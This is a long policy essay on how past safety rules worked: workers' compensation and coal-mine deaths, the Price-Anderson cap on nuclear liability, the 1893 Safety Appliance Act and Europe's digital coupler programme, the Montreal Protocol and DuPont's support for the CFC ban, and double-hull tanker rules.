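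Deaths are the best test of whether compensation made work safer, because reports of serious non-fatal injuries rose two- to tenfold once workers could claim for them. Fishback and Kantor review several studies, including one in which James Chelius found that deaths from machinery fell where states adopted liability or compensation laws. David Buffum reanalyzed the same data and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance, but he also found that railroad accidents fell after Congress made the railroads liable.

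In coal mining, compensation and liability laws appear to have raised death rates. Fishback compared 23 coal states between 1903 and 1930, allowing for mining regulations, machinery and the price of coal. Death rates were 28% higher under compensation laws and 20% higher under laws that only strengthened employers' liability. Buffum's separate analysis gave similar figures. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but Fishback and Kantor think that miners took more risks. Miners earned more by loading more coal, so they lost income when they stopped to prop up the roof, and they had less reason to stop once their families could expect some compensation if it fell.

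Mine owners also had a reason to prevent these deaths, and insurers offered safer mines lower premiums. But miners worked alone in scattered rooms, and a foreman might need a whole day to visit sixty men, compared with about two hours in a factory. Owners found it cheaper to pay for the accidents than to hire enough foremen. Manufacturers, by contrast, could install a blade guard once and leave it in place.

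Fishback and Kantor argue that the miners were no worse off, since they had chosen higher earnings over safety. That is true only if they judged the danger correctly. The coal result also may not apply elsewhere. *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury* (2020) examined recent changes in state benefits and found no effect on injuries. Liability should fall on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply, and a miner deciding whether to prop up his roof was often better able to do that than his employer.

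### Nuclear accidents and the limit on liability

A mine owner could afford to pay for a roof fall, but a nuclear accident can cost more than the plant's owner is worth. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which caps what the industry must pay the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes the cap as encouraging private investors.

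The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how nuclear reactor owners cover the damage from an accident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total coverage to about $16.3 billion for one accident. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

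No American accident has come close. Claims from Three Mile Island came to about $71 million in today's money. But the 2011 disaster at three Fukushima reactors has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. If a single American reactor caused that much damage, the industry would pay 18% of the cost. A utility that owned only that reactor would pay $166 million after the accident, or about 0.2%. It would also lose the plant, which may worry its managers more than the claims.

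Opponents call the cap a subsidy, because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against its worst accidents and so makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. The system also weakens the incentive to choose a safer design. Reactor owners must accept all the liability, so the companies that design reactors pay none of it directly. Nearly all the money comes from the shared layer, and the owner of each large reactor pays the same share, however safe the reactor is. A utility whose reactor could not melt down would still owe $166 million after someone else's accident. In 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065, and the campaign group Beyond Nuclear objects in *Price-Anderson Act renewal hidden from public* that Congress held no public hearing first.

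Supporters reply that the industry would not have existed without a cap on liability, and the industry still considers the cap essential for new reactors. They also say that victims are better protected than they would be by an ordinary lawsuit, which might take years and end with a bankrupt utility. After a severe release, owners give up most of their legal defenses, and the American Nuclear Society points out that one federal court hears all the claims.

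That last argument is stronger than it may appear, because removing the cap would not enable a utility to pay $90 billion. Japanese law sets no limit on an operator's liability, yet the government had to step in after Fukushima. Bankruptcy also limits what a company can be made to pay, and for a small company that limit may be far below $16.3 billion. The shared layer also gives every owner a reason to care how others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's reactors, though fear of stricter regulation was probably a larger motive than the shared payments.

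The argument justifies pooling the risk, but not charging safe and dangerous reactors the same amount. Congress could keep the total the same and base each owner's share on features an inspector can check, such as whether the core cools itself without power. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where customers put little pressure on firms. But for AI, he expects it to need a carefully designed mandate and a specialized insurer. Even then, insurers can charge only for losses they agree to cover. To prevent accidents that exceed this coverage, a government has to set safety requirements in advance, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it licenses a plant.

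## Setting a shared standard: couplers and air brakes on American railroads

Unlike a factory owner who bought a safer boiler, a railroad that bought safer couplers and brakes depended on other companies to get the full benefit, because its freight cars ran in trains with theirs. By the late 1880s both devices looked likely to save money as well as brakemen's lives, but only if most railroads fitted compatible types.

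### Coupling and braking by hand

Most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers, which were cheap to make. To join two cars, a brakeman stood between them as they rolled together, guided an iron loop on one car into a socket on the other, and dropped a pin through it. The cars could crush his hand if he was slow, or his body if he stood in the wrong place. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* calls missing fingers the badge of an experienced worker.

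The equipment also varied from one railroad to the next. Heavy blocks on either side of the coupler absorbed shocks, and a man coupling cars had only the space between the blocks to work in. An 1879 survey of five railroads, cited by the rail heritage group ORHF, found that this space ranged from 12½ to 28 inches.

Brakemen slowed a freight train by walking along the roofs of the moving cars and turning a handwheel on each one. Some fell, especially in rain and ice, and others struck low bridges. In 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993).

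In 1873 Eli Janney, a shop clerk, patented a coupler that works like two hands with their bent fingers hooked together. When the cars meet, a hinged iron knuckle swings shut and a lock drops to hold it. A worker standing beside the car can uncouple it by pulling a lever. The coupler also removed most of the slack between cars, which reduced damage to freight.

George Westinghouse's first air brake, from 1869, sent compressed air from the locomotive to the brakes on each car. If a hose burst or the train broke in two, the brakes failed. His later automatic brake put a tank of compressed air under every car and filled it through a pipe running the length of the train. To stop, the engineer lets air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure makes a valve on each car release air from the tank, and that air presses the brake shoes against the wheels. If the train breaks in two, air escapes from the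 pipe in the same way, so the brakes stop both halves.

### Why one railroad gained little alone

Suppose a new coupler costs $60 a car and would save the car's owner $100 in labor and damage if every car it met had one too. If cars meet at random, the saving is $100 times the share of other cars with the coupler. When 30% have it, an owner who fits one more car saves $30, for a net loss of $30. He breaks even at 60% and gains $40 when every car has it. The operating gain, g, in the adoption formula therefore depends on how many other cars have the coupler. Companies can stay locked in to the old coupler even though every one of them would be better off if they all switched.

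The early benefits are even smaller for workers. If half of all cars have the new coupler, only a quarter of couplings join two cars that both have it. In the rest, a worker must still go between the cars.

Any car with an old link-and-pin coupler could join any other with the right link. By the mid-1880s inventors had patented a vast number of automatic couplers, but many would not connect with one another, so two different automatic couplers could be worse than two old ones. Scientific American's *Car Builders Perplexed About Car Couplers* reports that the builders had endorsed no design but wanted any new coupler to join readily with those already in common use. Meanwhile, several states had begun to require safety couplers on new cars, but their rules conflicted, which was a serious problem for cars that crossed state lines.

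Air brakes raised a similar difficulty, because one car without an air pipe cut off the air to every car behind it. During the transition, crews usually put the cars with air brakes directly behind the engine, as the railroad history blog Rolly Martin Country (2025) explains. But if only a few cars had air brakes, the rest of the train ran into them from behind when they braked, and the crew still needed men on the roofs to work the hand brakes.

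Passenger trains got air brakes much sooner than freight trains. They were shorter and usually kept the same cars together, so a railroad could equip a whole train and benefit at once. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) also attributes the delay on freight trains to technical problems with the brake and to the way brakemen were organized.

### From trials to a law

The Master Car Builders' Association, whose members designed, bought and repaired the railroads' cars, could have chosen a standard coupler early. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, its members were under pressure to expand their fleets cheaply and put off the question year after year. They began serious tests in 1885 and chose the Janney type in 1887. The next year the association obtained a partial waiver of the patent, which let other manufacturers copy the shape of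 the coupling faces while designing their own locks and other parts. However, railroads did not have to follow the association's recommendation.

The association also tested brakes on long freight trains near Burlington, Iowa, from 1886. In the first trials, the signal to brake traveled so slowly down the pipe that the front cars slowed while the rear ones were still rolling at full speed. According to Rolly Martin Country, the impact threw observers against the end of their car, even those who had surrounded themselves with pillows. Westinghouse then redesigned the valve so that each car also let air out of the pipe, which passed the signal along much faster. After further trials in 1887–88, his brake became the standard, as HowStuffWorks recounts.

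Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former army chaplain, began campaigning for safer couplers and brakes in the 1870s after he saw a brakeman lose fingers while coupling cars. As a state railroad commissioner, he followed the brake trials and pressed the companies to act. He later helped pass an Iowa safety law and lobbied Congress for a national one. The railroad unions supported him, but most railroads objected to the cost.

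In 1889–90 the new Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) published the first federal accident statistics. Earlier lists of workers' deaths, some of which McDonald reprints, included causes such as defective track and negligence but had no entry for coupling cars, which killed men one at a time and seldom made the news. Congress learned from the federal figures how many men were dying while coupling cars. By 1891, McDonald writes, almost everyone involved agreed that something had to be done, and some railroads preferred a single federal rule to a different one in each state.

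### What the 1893 act required

Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, in March 1893. From 1 January 1898, cars in interstate traffic had to have couplers "coupling automatically by impact" that men could release without going between the cars. Every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen using the handwheels. The coupler rule was a performance standard that named no design.

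Other parts of the act dealt with compatibility and enforcement:

- The railroads' own association had 90 days to choose a standard height for couplers. If it failed to do so, the ICC would choose one.
- A railroad that had fitted enough air brakes could refuse other companies' cars that lacked them.
- Each violation carried a $100 penalty.
- A worker hurt by unlawful equipment no longer lost his claim because he had known of the danger and stayed in the job. (The 1908 liability law later went further.)
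- The ICC could give railroads more time for good cause.

The exchange of cars between railroads had discouraged them from fitting air brakes. Once railroads had the right to refuse cars without air brakes, a company that was slow to fit them risked losing traffic from the lines it connected with.

The ICC eventually extended the railroads' deadline to 1 August 1900. A severe depression had begun in 1893, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* explains that the railroads could not afford to take their unequipped cars out of service.

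Four days after that deadline, a brakeman named Johnson was told to couple a Southern Pacific locomotive to a dining car at Promontory, Utah. Both had automatic couplers, but one was a Janney and the other a Miller hook, and the two would not join. He went between the vehicles and lost his hand. A lower court ruled against him, partly because each vehicle had an automatic coupler. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, ruling that railroads could use different couplers as long as they worked with each other.

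Congress had also not defined how many power brakes were "enough." A second act, in 1903, required them on at least half the cars in a train, and the ICC raised the minimum to 75% in 1905 and 85% in 1910.

### How much safer the work became

Aldrich compares deaths per thousand trainmen per year in the two countries. His British group includes guards, brakemen and the men who sorted cars in the yards.

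| | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| American, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| American, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| British, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| British, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

The American death rate from coupling fell by 55% and the rate from braking by 38%, but the rate from all causes fell by only 14%. Between 1895 and 1901 the overall rate rose, because deaths from other causes increased from 2.8 to 4.5 per thousand. Traffic was light in 1895 and heavy in 1901, which probably explains part of the increase. Better brakes also let the railroads run longer and heavier trains, so the railroads may have used some of the benefit to increase output instead of safety.

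British railways kept their hand-operated couplings, yet their coupling deaths fell by 21% and their deaths from all causes by almost half. British workers increasingly used a hooked pole to join cars from the side. Some of the American improvement might therefore have come without automatic couplers. But coupling had been nearly twice as deadly in America as in Britain, and by 1901 it was about equally dangerous in both countries.

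It is harder to say how much of this was due to the law. Aldrich reports that railroads began fitting the equipment after 1888 because it raised productivity as well as safety. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75% to 80% of its freight cars, according to historical notes published by Stanford University. Its trains crossed high mountains, where hand braking was slow and especially dangerous, so it had more to gain from air brakes than most railroads did.

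McDonald's yearly figures include 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen in 1893, or 1.73 per thousand, which is exactly the rate Aldrich gives for 1889. Aldrich's figure may belong to 1893, in which case the whole decline in the table came after the act. Coupling injuries fell from 49 per thousand trainmen in 1893 to 28 in 1899 and 11 in 1901, just after the deadline.

Fitting automatic couplers at a steady rate would have produced a similarly sudden drop, so the drop alone doesn't show that the law caused it. Raising the share of cars with automatic couplers from 50% to 70% reduces the share of couplings that involve an old coupler from 75% to 51%. Going from 80% to 100% reduces it from 36% to zero, so the last cars make more difference. Most likely, the railroads would have equipped most of their cars anyway, and the law made the owners who had waited longest equip the rest years sooner.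 By 1910, 99.3% of cars had automatic couplers, according to Chest of Books' *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*.

### Europe's unfinished change

In most of Europe, a worker still couples freight wagons by standing between them, lifting a heavy shackle over a hook and tightening it with a screw. The European Union is now trying to replace this with Digital Automatic Coupling (DAC), which joins the wagons, their air pipes, and a power and data line in one step.

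The economics resemble those of the 1880s. The European Commission's *Digital Automatic Coupling* (2023) estimates that fitting the couplers to about 410,000 wagons and 17,000 locomotives would cost €11 billion to €15 billion. The benefits would be 1.9 to 2.8 times the costs over 30 years, but only 0.5 to 1.0 times the costs over ten years, the longest period rail operators usually consider. About half the benefits come from moving freight off the roads, which reduces pollution and congestion but earns the wagon owners little.

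*Summary on draft DAC deployment funding/financing mechanisms* (de la Haye, 2024) puts the cost at €13 billion in 2021 prices and adds that inflation alone could raise it by €2 billion. Even that may be too low. Some rail associations think the most advanced version could cost €40,000 to €45,000 per vehicle. A survey presented in June 2026 found at least 500,000 wagons in use, so at that price equipping the wagons alone would cost €20 billion or more.

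De la Haye concludes that companies will not make the change without help, because the first to switch would face high costs and risks, and those who paid would often not be the ones who benefited. American railroads, by contrast, owned most of their freight cars and employed the brakemen, so the same companies usually paid for the equipment and saved on labor.

The Americans also had an easier transition. Early Janney couplers had a slot for the old link, so railroads could change their cars over several years. A DAC wagon cannot couple to one with a screw coupler. The Commission's analysis therefore proposed converting the approximately 210,000 wagons that regularly run in mixed trains within two or three weeks. Japan's state railway did something similar in July 1925, when it changed nearly all the couplers on its main island in a day, but it was a single owner operating in one country.

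Progress has been slower than planned. In 2024 de la Haye expected up to 100 trial trains to enter service from the end of 2026. *Programme Board Meeting 03 March 2026 Minutes* (2026), from Europe's Rail, the partnership that coordinates the work, lists seven, across nine countries. The partnership reports successful tests of couplers from different suppliers and a 30% cut in the time needed to fit a wagon. The suppliers have agreed to share patents for the trial trains but will not settle terms for the full fleet until about 2028.

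Locomotives are the biggest obstacle. They need a hybrid coupler that can couple to both old and new wagons, and Engelmann (2026), in *DAC Migration Roadmap Review III*, reports that most of the types examined have problems such as excess weight or a weak frame. Manufacturers have been reluctant to supply data because nobody is paying for their engineers' time. UNIFE (2026), the manufacturers' association, supports DAC but sees difficulties even with new locomotives. By June 2026, teams in four countries had received offers from coupler suppliers, according to Europe's Rail's *DAC Deployment Group Informal Meeting 10 June 2026 Minutes* (2026).

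Engelmann says the programme has paused its work on funding and on a new cost-benefit analysis until the trial trains produce results, probably between 2027 and 2029. He also questions whether a single rapid conversion is feasible, and says cancellation is possible if the couplers prove too expensive. Governments are still paying for trials. Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026) reports that Germany committed nearly €36 million more in September 2026. But nobody has set a deadline for converting every wagon. Under Europe's Rail's *Decision of the High-Level Deployment Group adopting the DAC Deployment Group remits* (2026), the group in charge can only make recommendations to the companies.

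### When a shared standard is the missing piece

A useful test is whether a firm would keep the safer device if all its rivals had it and the law requiring it lapsed. An American railroad in 1901 would have kept its Janney couplers, because a car without them had become a nuisance to everyone, including its owner. When firms would keep the device, the main task is to get the whole industry to switch at about the same time, and enforcement becomes easier as more firms comply. If they would drop it, they are in a race to the bottom, and a common design will not help much unless someone keeps enforcing its use.

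Other signs are that firms are waiting to see which version wins, or that early adopters complain more about the lack of compatible partners than about the price. The standard should then cover only the parts that have to fit together, as the car builders' did, so manufacturers can keep improving the rest. Any company with a patent on those parts must agree to share it before the deadline is set, or the rule will give that company a monopoly.

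If possible, the new device should also work with the old one during the phase-in. Where it cannot, as with DAC, the change requires a common date and a body with the power to enforce it. It may also require public money, because agreeing on a coupler does not make it profitable for a wagon owner who will see little of the benefit within ten years.

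## Winning the support of producers: the replacement of CFCs

A railroad in 1901 would have kept its automatic couplers without a law, but a refrigerator maker in 1985 had no similar reason to give up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer. The substitutes cost more and cooled no better. Refrigerator makers also faced no threat of liability, because nobody could trace a case of skin cancer to a particular refrigerator. Yet developed countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996. By then DuPont, the largest producer, had pressed for a faster ban because it expected to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs if customers could no longer buy CFCs.

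### Substitutes nobody would buy

Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide, which could poison people when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley (the engineer behind leaded gasoline) and his colleagues developed CFCs, which were cheap, did not burn and were not toxic in ordinary use. Manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow insulating foam and clean electronic circuits. By the mid-1970s DuPont, which called its CFCs Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

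CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out what happens to them instead. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then attacks ozone, a form of oxygen that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

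The second reaction frees the chlorine atom to start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes DuPont's response. The company promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, helped pay for the research, and asked the government to wait two or three years for the results. But in 1975, before the government acted, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other customers followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and in 1978 the government banned most remaining aerosol uses. CFCs were easier to replace in aerosols than in other uses because cheap propellants such as butane worked well in many products.

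European governments did not follow, so their producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20% of the world market. This left them with too many factories, and for more than a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation.

By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs in their remaining uses, but each was too toxic or too expensive. Interest in regulation then faded. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration disliked the idea of further rules. DuPont stopped funding the work on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

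The federal standards laboratory, now called NIST, began studying alternative refrigerants in 1982, as DuPont's research stopped. It later sold software that predicted how mixtures of them would behave. *Economic Assessment of the NIST Alternative Refrigerants Research Program* (Shedlick, Link and Scott, 1998) surveyed companies that used the results and estimated the benefits at almost four times the cost.

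### From the ozone hole to a ban

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted this, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine was the cause. But the idea of a hole in the sky alarmed the public more than a slow decline had.

DuPont reviewed the evidence in June 1986. Joe Steed, an environmental manager, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, found that if CFC production kept growing, ozone would fall significantly in nearly every scenario they tested. Steed also thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. That September, the trade association DuPont had helped set up to resist regulation came out in favor of international limits, and DuPont did the same soon after.

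At first it wanted only to stop production from growing. But as Maxwell and Briscoe point out, customers in a growing market would not stay with a chemical that might run short, so producers understood that a freeze would lead to substitutes. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to hold CFCs at their 1986 level by 1990 and cut them to half that level by 1999. DuPont, which had wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, supported the treaty because it was milder than the law the company expected at home.

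Within weeks, aircraft measurements linked the hole to chlorine. In March 1988 an international panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Less than a week later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

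### A few dollars on a refrigerator

DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but a refrigerator contains so little of either that the difference would add little to its cost. Suppose a $600 refrigerator holds half a pound of CFCs in its cooling circuit and two pounds in its foam, at 70 cents a pound. These figures are assumed, but roughly realistic for the 1980s.

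| Price of the chemical | Cost per refrigerator | Added to a $600 price |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs at 70 cents a pound | $1.75 | – |
| Substitute at 5 times the price | $8.75 | $7.00 (1.2%) |
| Substitute at 10 times the price | $17.50 | $15.75 (2.6%) |

No manufacturer would voluntarily spend even $7 per refrigerator on a benefit its customers could not notice. But if every manufacturer had to, hardly anyone would go without a refrigerator because of the extra cost, and the chemical company's sales per refrigerator would rise as much as tenfold.

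The table leaves out the cost of redesigning compressors and factories, which was manageable if companies had time. Owners of existing equipment had more to fear, because they had spent billions of dollars on machines that needed CFCs, and DuPont's 1988 announcement made them worry about supplies.

### Profit, science or diplomacy

DuPont said that science alone had driven its decision. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 pledge. Heckert recalled that "as soon as hard evidence did appear, we didn't hesitate to act."

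Maxwell and Briscoe think the company made the important decision in 1986, before anyone had shown that chlorine caused the ozone hole, and that it understood by then what it could gain. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would need difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small producers out. Even in 1995, three companies had 90% of the fluorocarbon capacity that Shedlick and colleagues list.

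A producer gains from a ban when

m₂ × q₂ − k > m₁ × q₁

where m₁ and q₁ are its profit per pound and yearly sales of the old product, m₂ and q₂ are the same for the substitute, and k is the yearly cost of the new plants. Say a company sells 200 million pounds of CFCs at a profit of 5 cents each, or $10 million a year. After a worldwide ban it would sell half as much of the substitute at a profit of $1 a pound. If new plants cost it $50 million a year, it would be left with $50 million. But if only its own government acted and it sold just 50 million pounds, it would make nothing.

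This invented company would have liked a worldwide ban from the start. But if calling for one might produce only a national ban, it should keep quiet unless the chance of worldwide action is above 20%, since a 20% chance of $50 million is worth the $10 million it already earns. Once a national ban looks likely anyway, it should campaign for a worldwide one. This reasoning fits DuPont's timing better than profit alone does, because margins had been thin since the late 1970s. It also fits the behavior of European producers, who shared DuPont's long-term interests but did not face the same threat at home. They resisted for longer and at first accepted only limits that allowed some growth.

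Some observers have suggested that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents were expiring. Company officials denied that patents had any influence. Their denial is plausible because the original CFC patents dated from around 1930 and had expired decades earlier.

Science still mattered a good deal. Without the ozone hole there would have been no credible threat of regulation, and the 1988 findings turned a plan to halve production into a plan to end it. We can't tell how DuPont's managers would have acted if acting on the same evidence would have lost the company money. Maxwell and Briscoe infer the company's motive from what it knew and stood to gain.

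Diplomats gave another account. Mustafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, saw the treaty as the start of an era of "environmental statesmanship", and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the negotiations in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). The negotiators clearly did more than approve DuPont's plans. The company had hoped to meet up to 40% of the former demand for CFCs with HCFCs, related chemicals that do less damage to ozone. But Congress, and later the treaty, limited HCFCs too. Congress also taxed CFCs to capture some of the extra profit that producers would make as supplies became scarce.

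The United States had strong reasons to act regardless of what DuPont wanted. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and produce about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Acting alone would have cost the same and still produced $1.4 trillion in benefits. DuPont's support probably made the treaty faster and easier to agree on, since the leading producer was no longer telling governments that substitutes were impossible.

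### Keeping other countries in

A country outside the treaty could have kept making cheap CFCs and sold them, or refrigerators that contained them, to everyone else. The protocol therefore banned members from buying CFCs from non-members, and later from selling CFCs to them or buying their products that contained CFCs. Non-members that could show they were meeting the protocol's limits were exempt.

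The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), regards these trade limits as central to the treaty's success. Suppose a country makes a million refrigerators a year for its own people, and joining would add $16 to the cost of each, or $16 million a year. It also exports 500,000 a year at a profit of $50 each, and would lose its sales to members if it stayed out. That loss would be $10 million if members buy 40% of its exports and $20 million if they buy 80%, so it would join only in the second case. The tipping point is 64%, and each country that joins makes membership more attractive to the rest.

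A threat to stop trading works only if other countries believe it, and they may doubt it because trade limits usually hurt both sides. Barrett argues that this threat was credible because, if members had kept trading freely, production would have moved to non-members, and members would have lost both the business and much of the benefit to the ozone layer.

Poorer countries objected, fairly, that industrialized countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs and now wanted everyone else to buy expensive substitutes from their chemical companies. The treaty gave developing countries ten more years to comply, and in London the richer members set up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the richer countries refused to make their companies license the new technology, so DuPont and its main rivals kept their advantage.

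Combining money with trade limits also helped with members that fell behind. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline. Other members restricted its exports, and several paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. Every country has now ratified the treaty.

### Greenhouse gases and illegal foam

Many users replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and so do not damage the ozone layer, but are powerful greenhouse gases. HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, warms the climate 1,430 times as much over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, so the switch also helped the climate. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. But demand for cooling was growing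 so fast that HFCs could have undone much of this gain.

DuPont again backed a limit on a product it sold. McFarland's 2013 slides, *The Montreal Protocol and Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)*, called the scientific case compelling and listed the company's own replacements, including one for cars with 99.7% less warming effect. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down HFCs. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, and that almost all members met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that the amendment will avoid 0.3°C to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

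The other failure was fraud. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once widely used in insulating foam, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. According to Axios' *UN report* (2023), CFC-11 emissions fell significantly after 2018.

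Foam makers can still save money by violating the ban, so it needs lasting enforcement. Air monitoring, not the countries' own reports, exposed the fraud. In November 2026, members failed to agree on how to run new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029. The Secretariat calls this adequate, but Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* reports that the treaty's own experts had estimated a need of $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion.

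The treaty itself also has a gap, because it exempts feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain that the exemption assumed only 0.5% of feedstocks would escape and production would decline. They find that continuing industrial emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. With pollution from space debris, the delay could reach a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's members put off a decision on feedstocks in November 2025 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Here producers may have an interest in opposing a stricter rule, because they need some of these feedstocks to make the newest refrigerants.

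Even so, members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the forecast from the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest available in full. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), has a published summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

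The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress because it depends heavily on the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The next year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, after unusually strong winds kept cold air trapped over Antarctica. NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that this hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its 2000 levels.

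### Finding the producers who would gain

A good place to start looking for support is a company that has shelved a safer substitute. It already knows roughly how to make the substitute and may have dropped it only because the cheaper product was legal. Patents, pilot plants and former research staff can reveal such projects. The next step is to compare the company's profits with and without a rule, as in the formula above, using its margins instead of its total sales, because a large business with thin margins may be easier to give up than a small, lucrative one.

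Which rule a company prefers also depends on what it expects to happen otherwise. DuPont became an ally when it feared a strict American law that would not bind its European rivals. A regulator that is credibly preparing a national rule can offer to seek a wider one, which gives the company a reason to help.

Its customers may still object, so it is worth working out how much the substitute adds to the price of the finished product, as with the refrigerator. Where the increase is small, owners of equipment that needs the old product are the most likely to resist. A phase-in or a reserve supply for repairs may satisfy them.

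Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The risk is that a company will help design a rule around its own product. DuPont wanted a slower schedule than the EPA did and a large role for HCFCs. Regulators can use a company's evidence that a substitute is feasible without letting it choose the substitute or the deadline. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs but left users free to choose how to replace them. DuPont had counted on electronics companies to buy a new solvent, but they found that they could clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or make boards that needed no cleaning.

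This approach is much weaker when anyone can make the substitute, which is why General Motors had no reason to campaign for alcohol fuel. The potential allies are then the suppliers, such as the farmers and distillers who would have sold the alcohol, and they are usually harder to organize than a few large chemical companies.

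## Making market access conditional on the safer design: double-hull tankers

Any large shipyard could build a double-hull oil tanker, so no producer had as strong a reason to campaign for these ships as DuPont had to campaign against CFCs. Governments also could not easily order shipowners to buy them, because an owner could avoid one country's rules by registering the ship in another. In 1990 the United States got around both problems by making double hulls a condition of entering its waters for tankers, wherever they were registered. Less than two years later, the International Maritime Organization adopted a similar rule.

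### What a second hull does, and what it costs

In a single-hull tanker, one layer of steel separates the oil from the sea. A double-hull tanker has a second layer about two meters inside the first. The space between them is empty when the ship is loaded. When the ship is unloaded, the space holds ballast water to keep the ship stable. A rock or another ship must pierce both layers before any oil escapes. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) concludes that a double-hull ship should spill nothing in a low-speed accident, but that high-speed accidents nearly always cause pollution.

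The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimates that replacing every single-hull tanker with a double-hull one would prevent four out of five spills from groundings and collisions, but only two-thirds of the oil loss. The second hull mostly prevents smaller spills, so the remaining ones would be about two-thirds larger on average.

The National Academies, the council's parent body, estimated that a double hull adds 9% to 17% to the cost of building a tanker and 5% to 13% to the cost of operating and maintaining it. Replacing the world's roughly 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ships and running the new ships for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than if the new ships had single hulls. The extra cost works out to 10 cents per barrel of oil, at most 1% of the delivered price.

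An owner who paid this premium when competitors did not had little hope of recovering it. According to the National Research Council, all tankers offered much the same service, newcomers could enter the market easily, and even the largest owner had less than 5% of the ships. Oil delivered in a double-hull tanker was worth no more than other oil, so customers paid the going rate. Spills mainly hurt fishermen, coastal towns and wildlife, and the law let owners limit what they paid for the damage. In 1990 only 4% of the world's tankers had double hulls.

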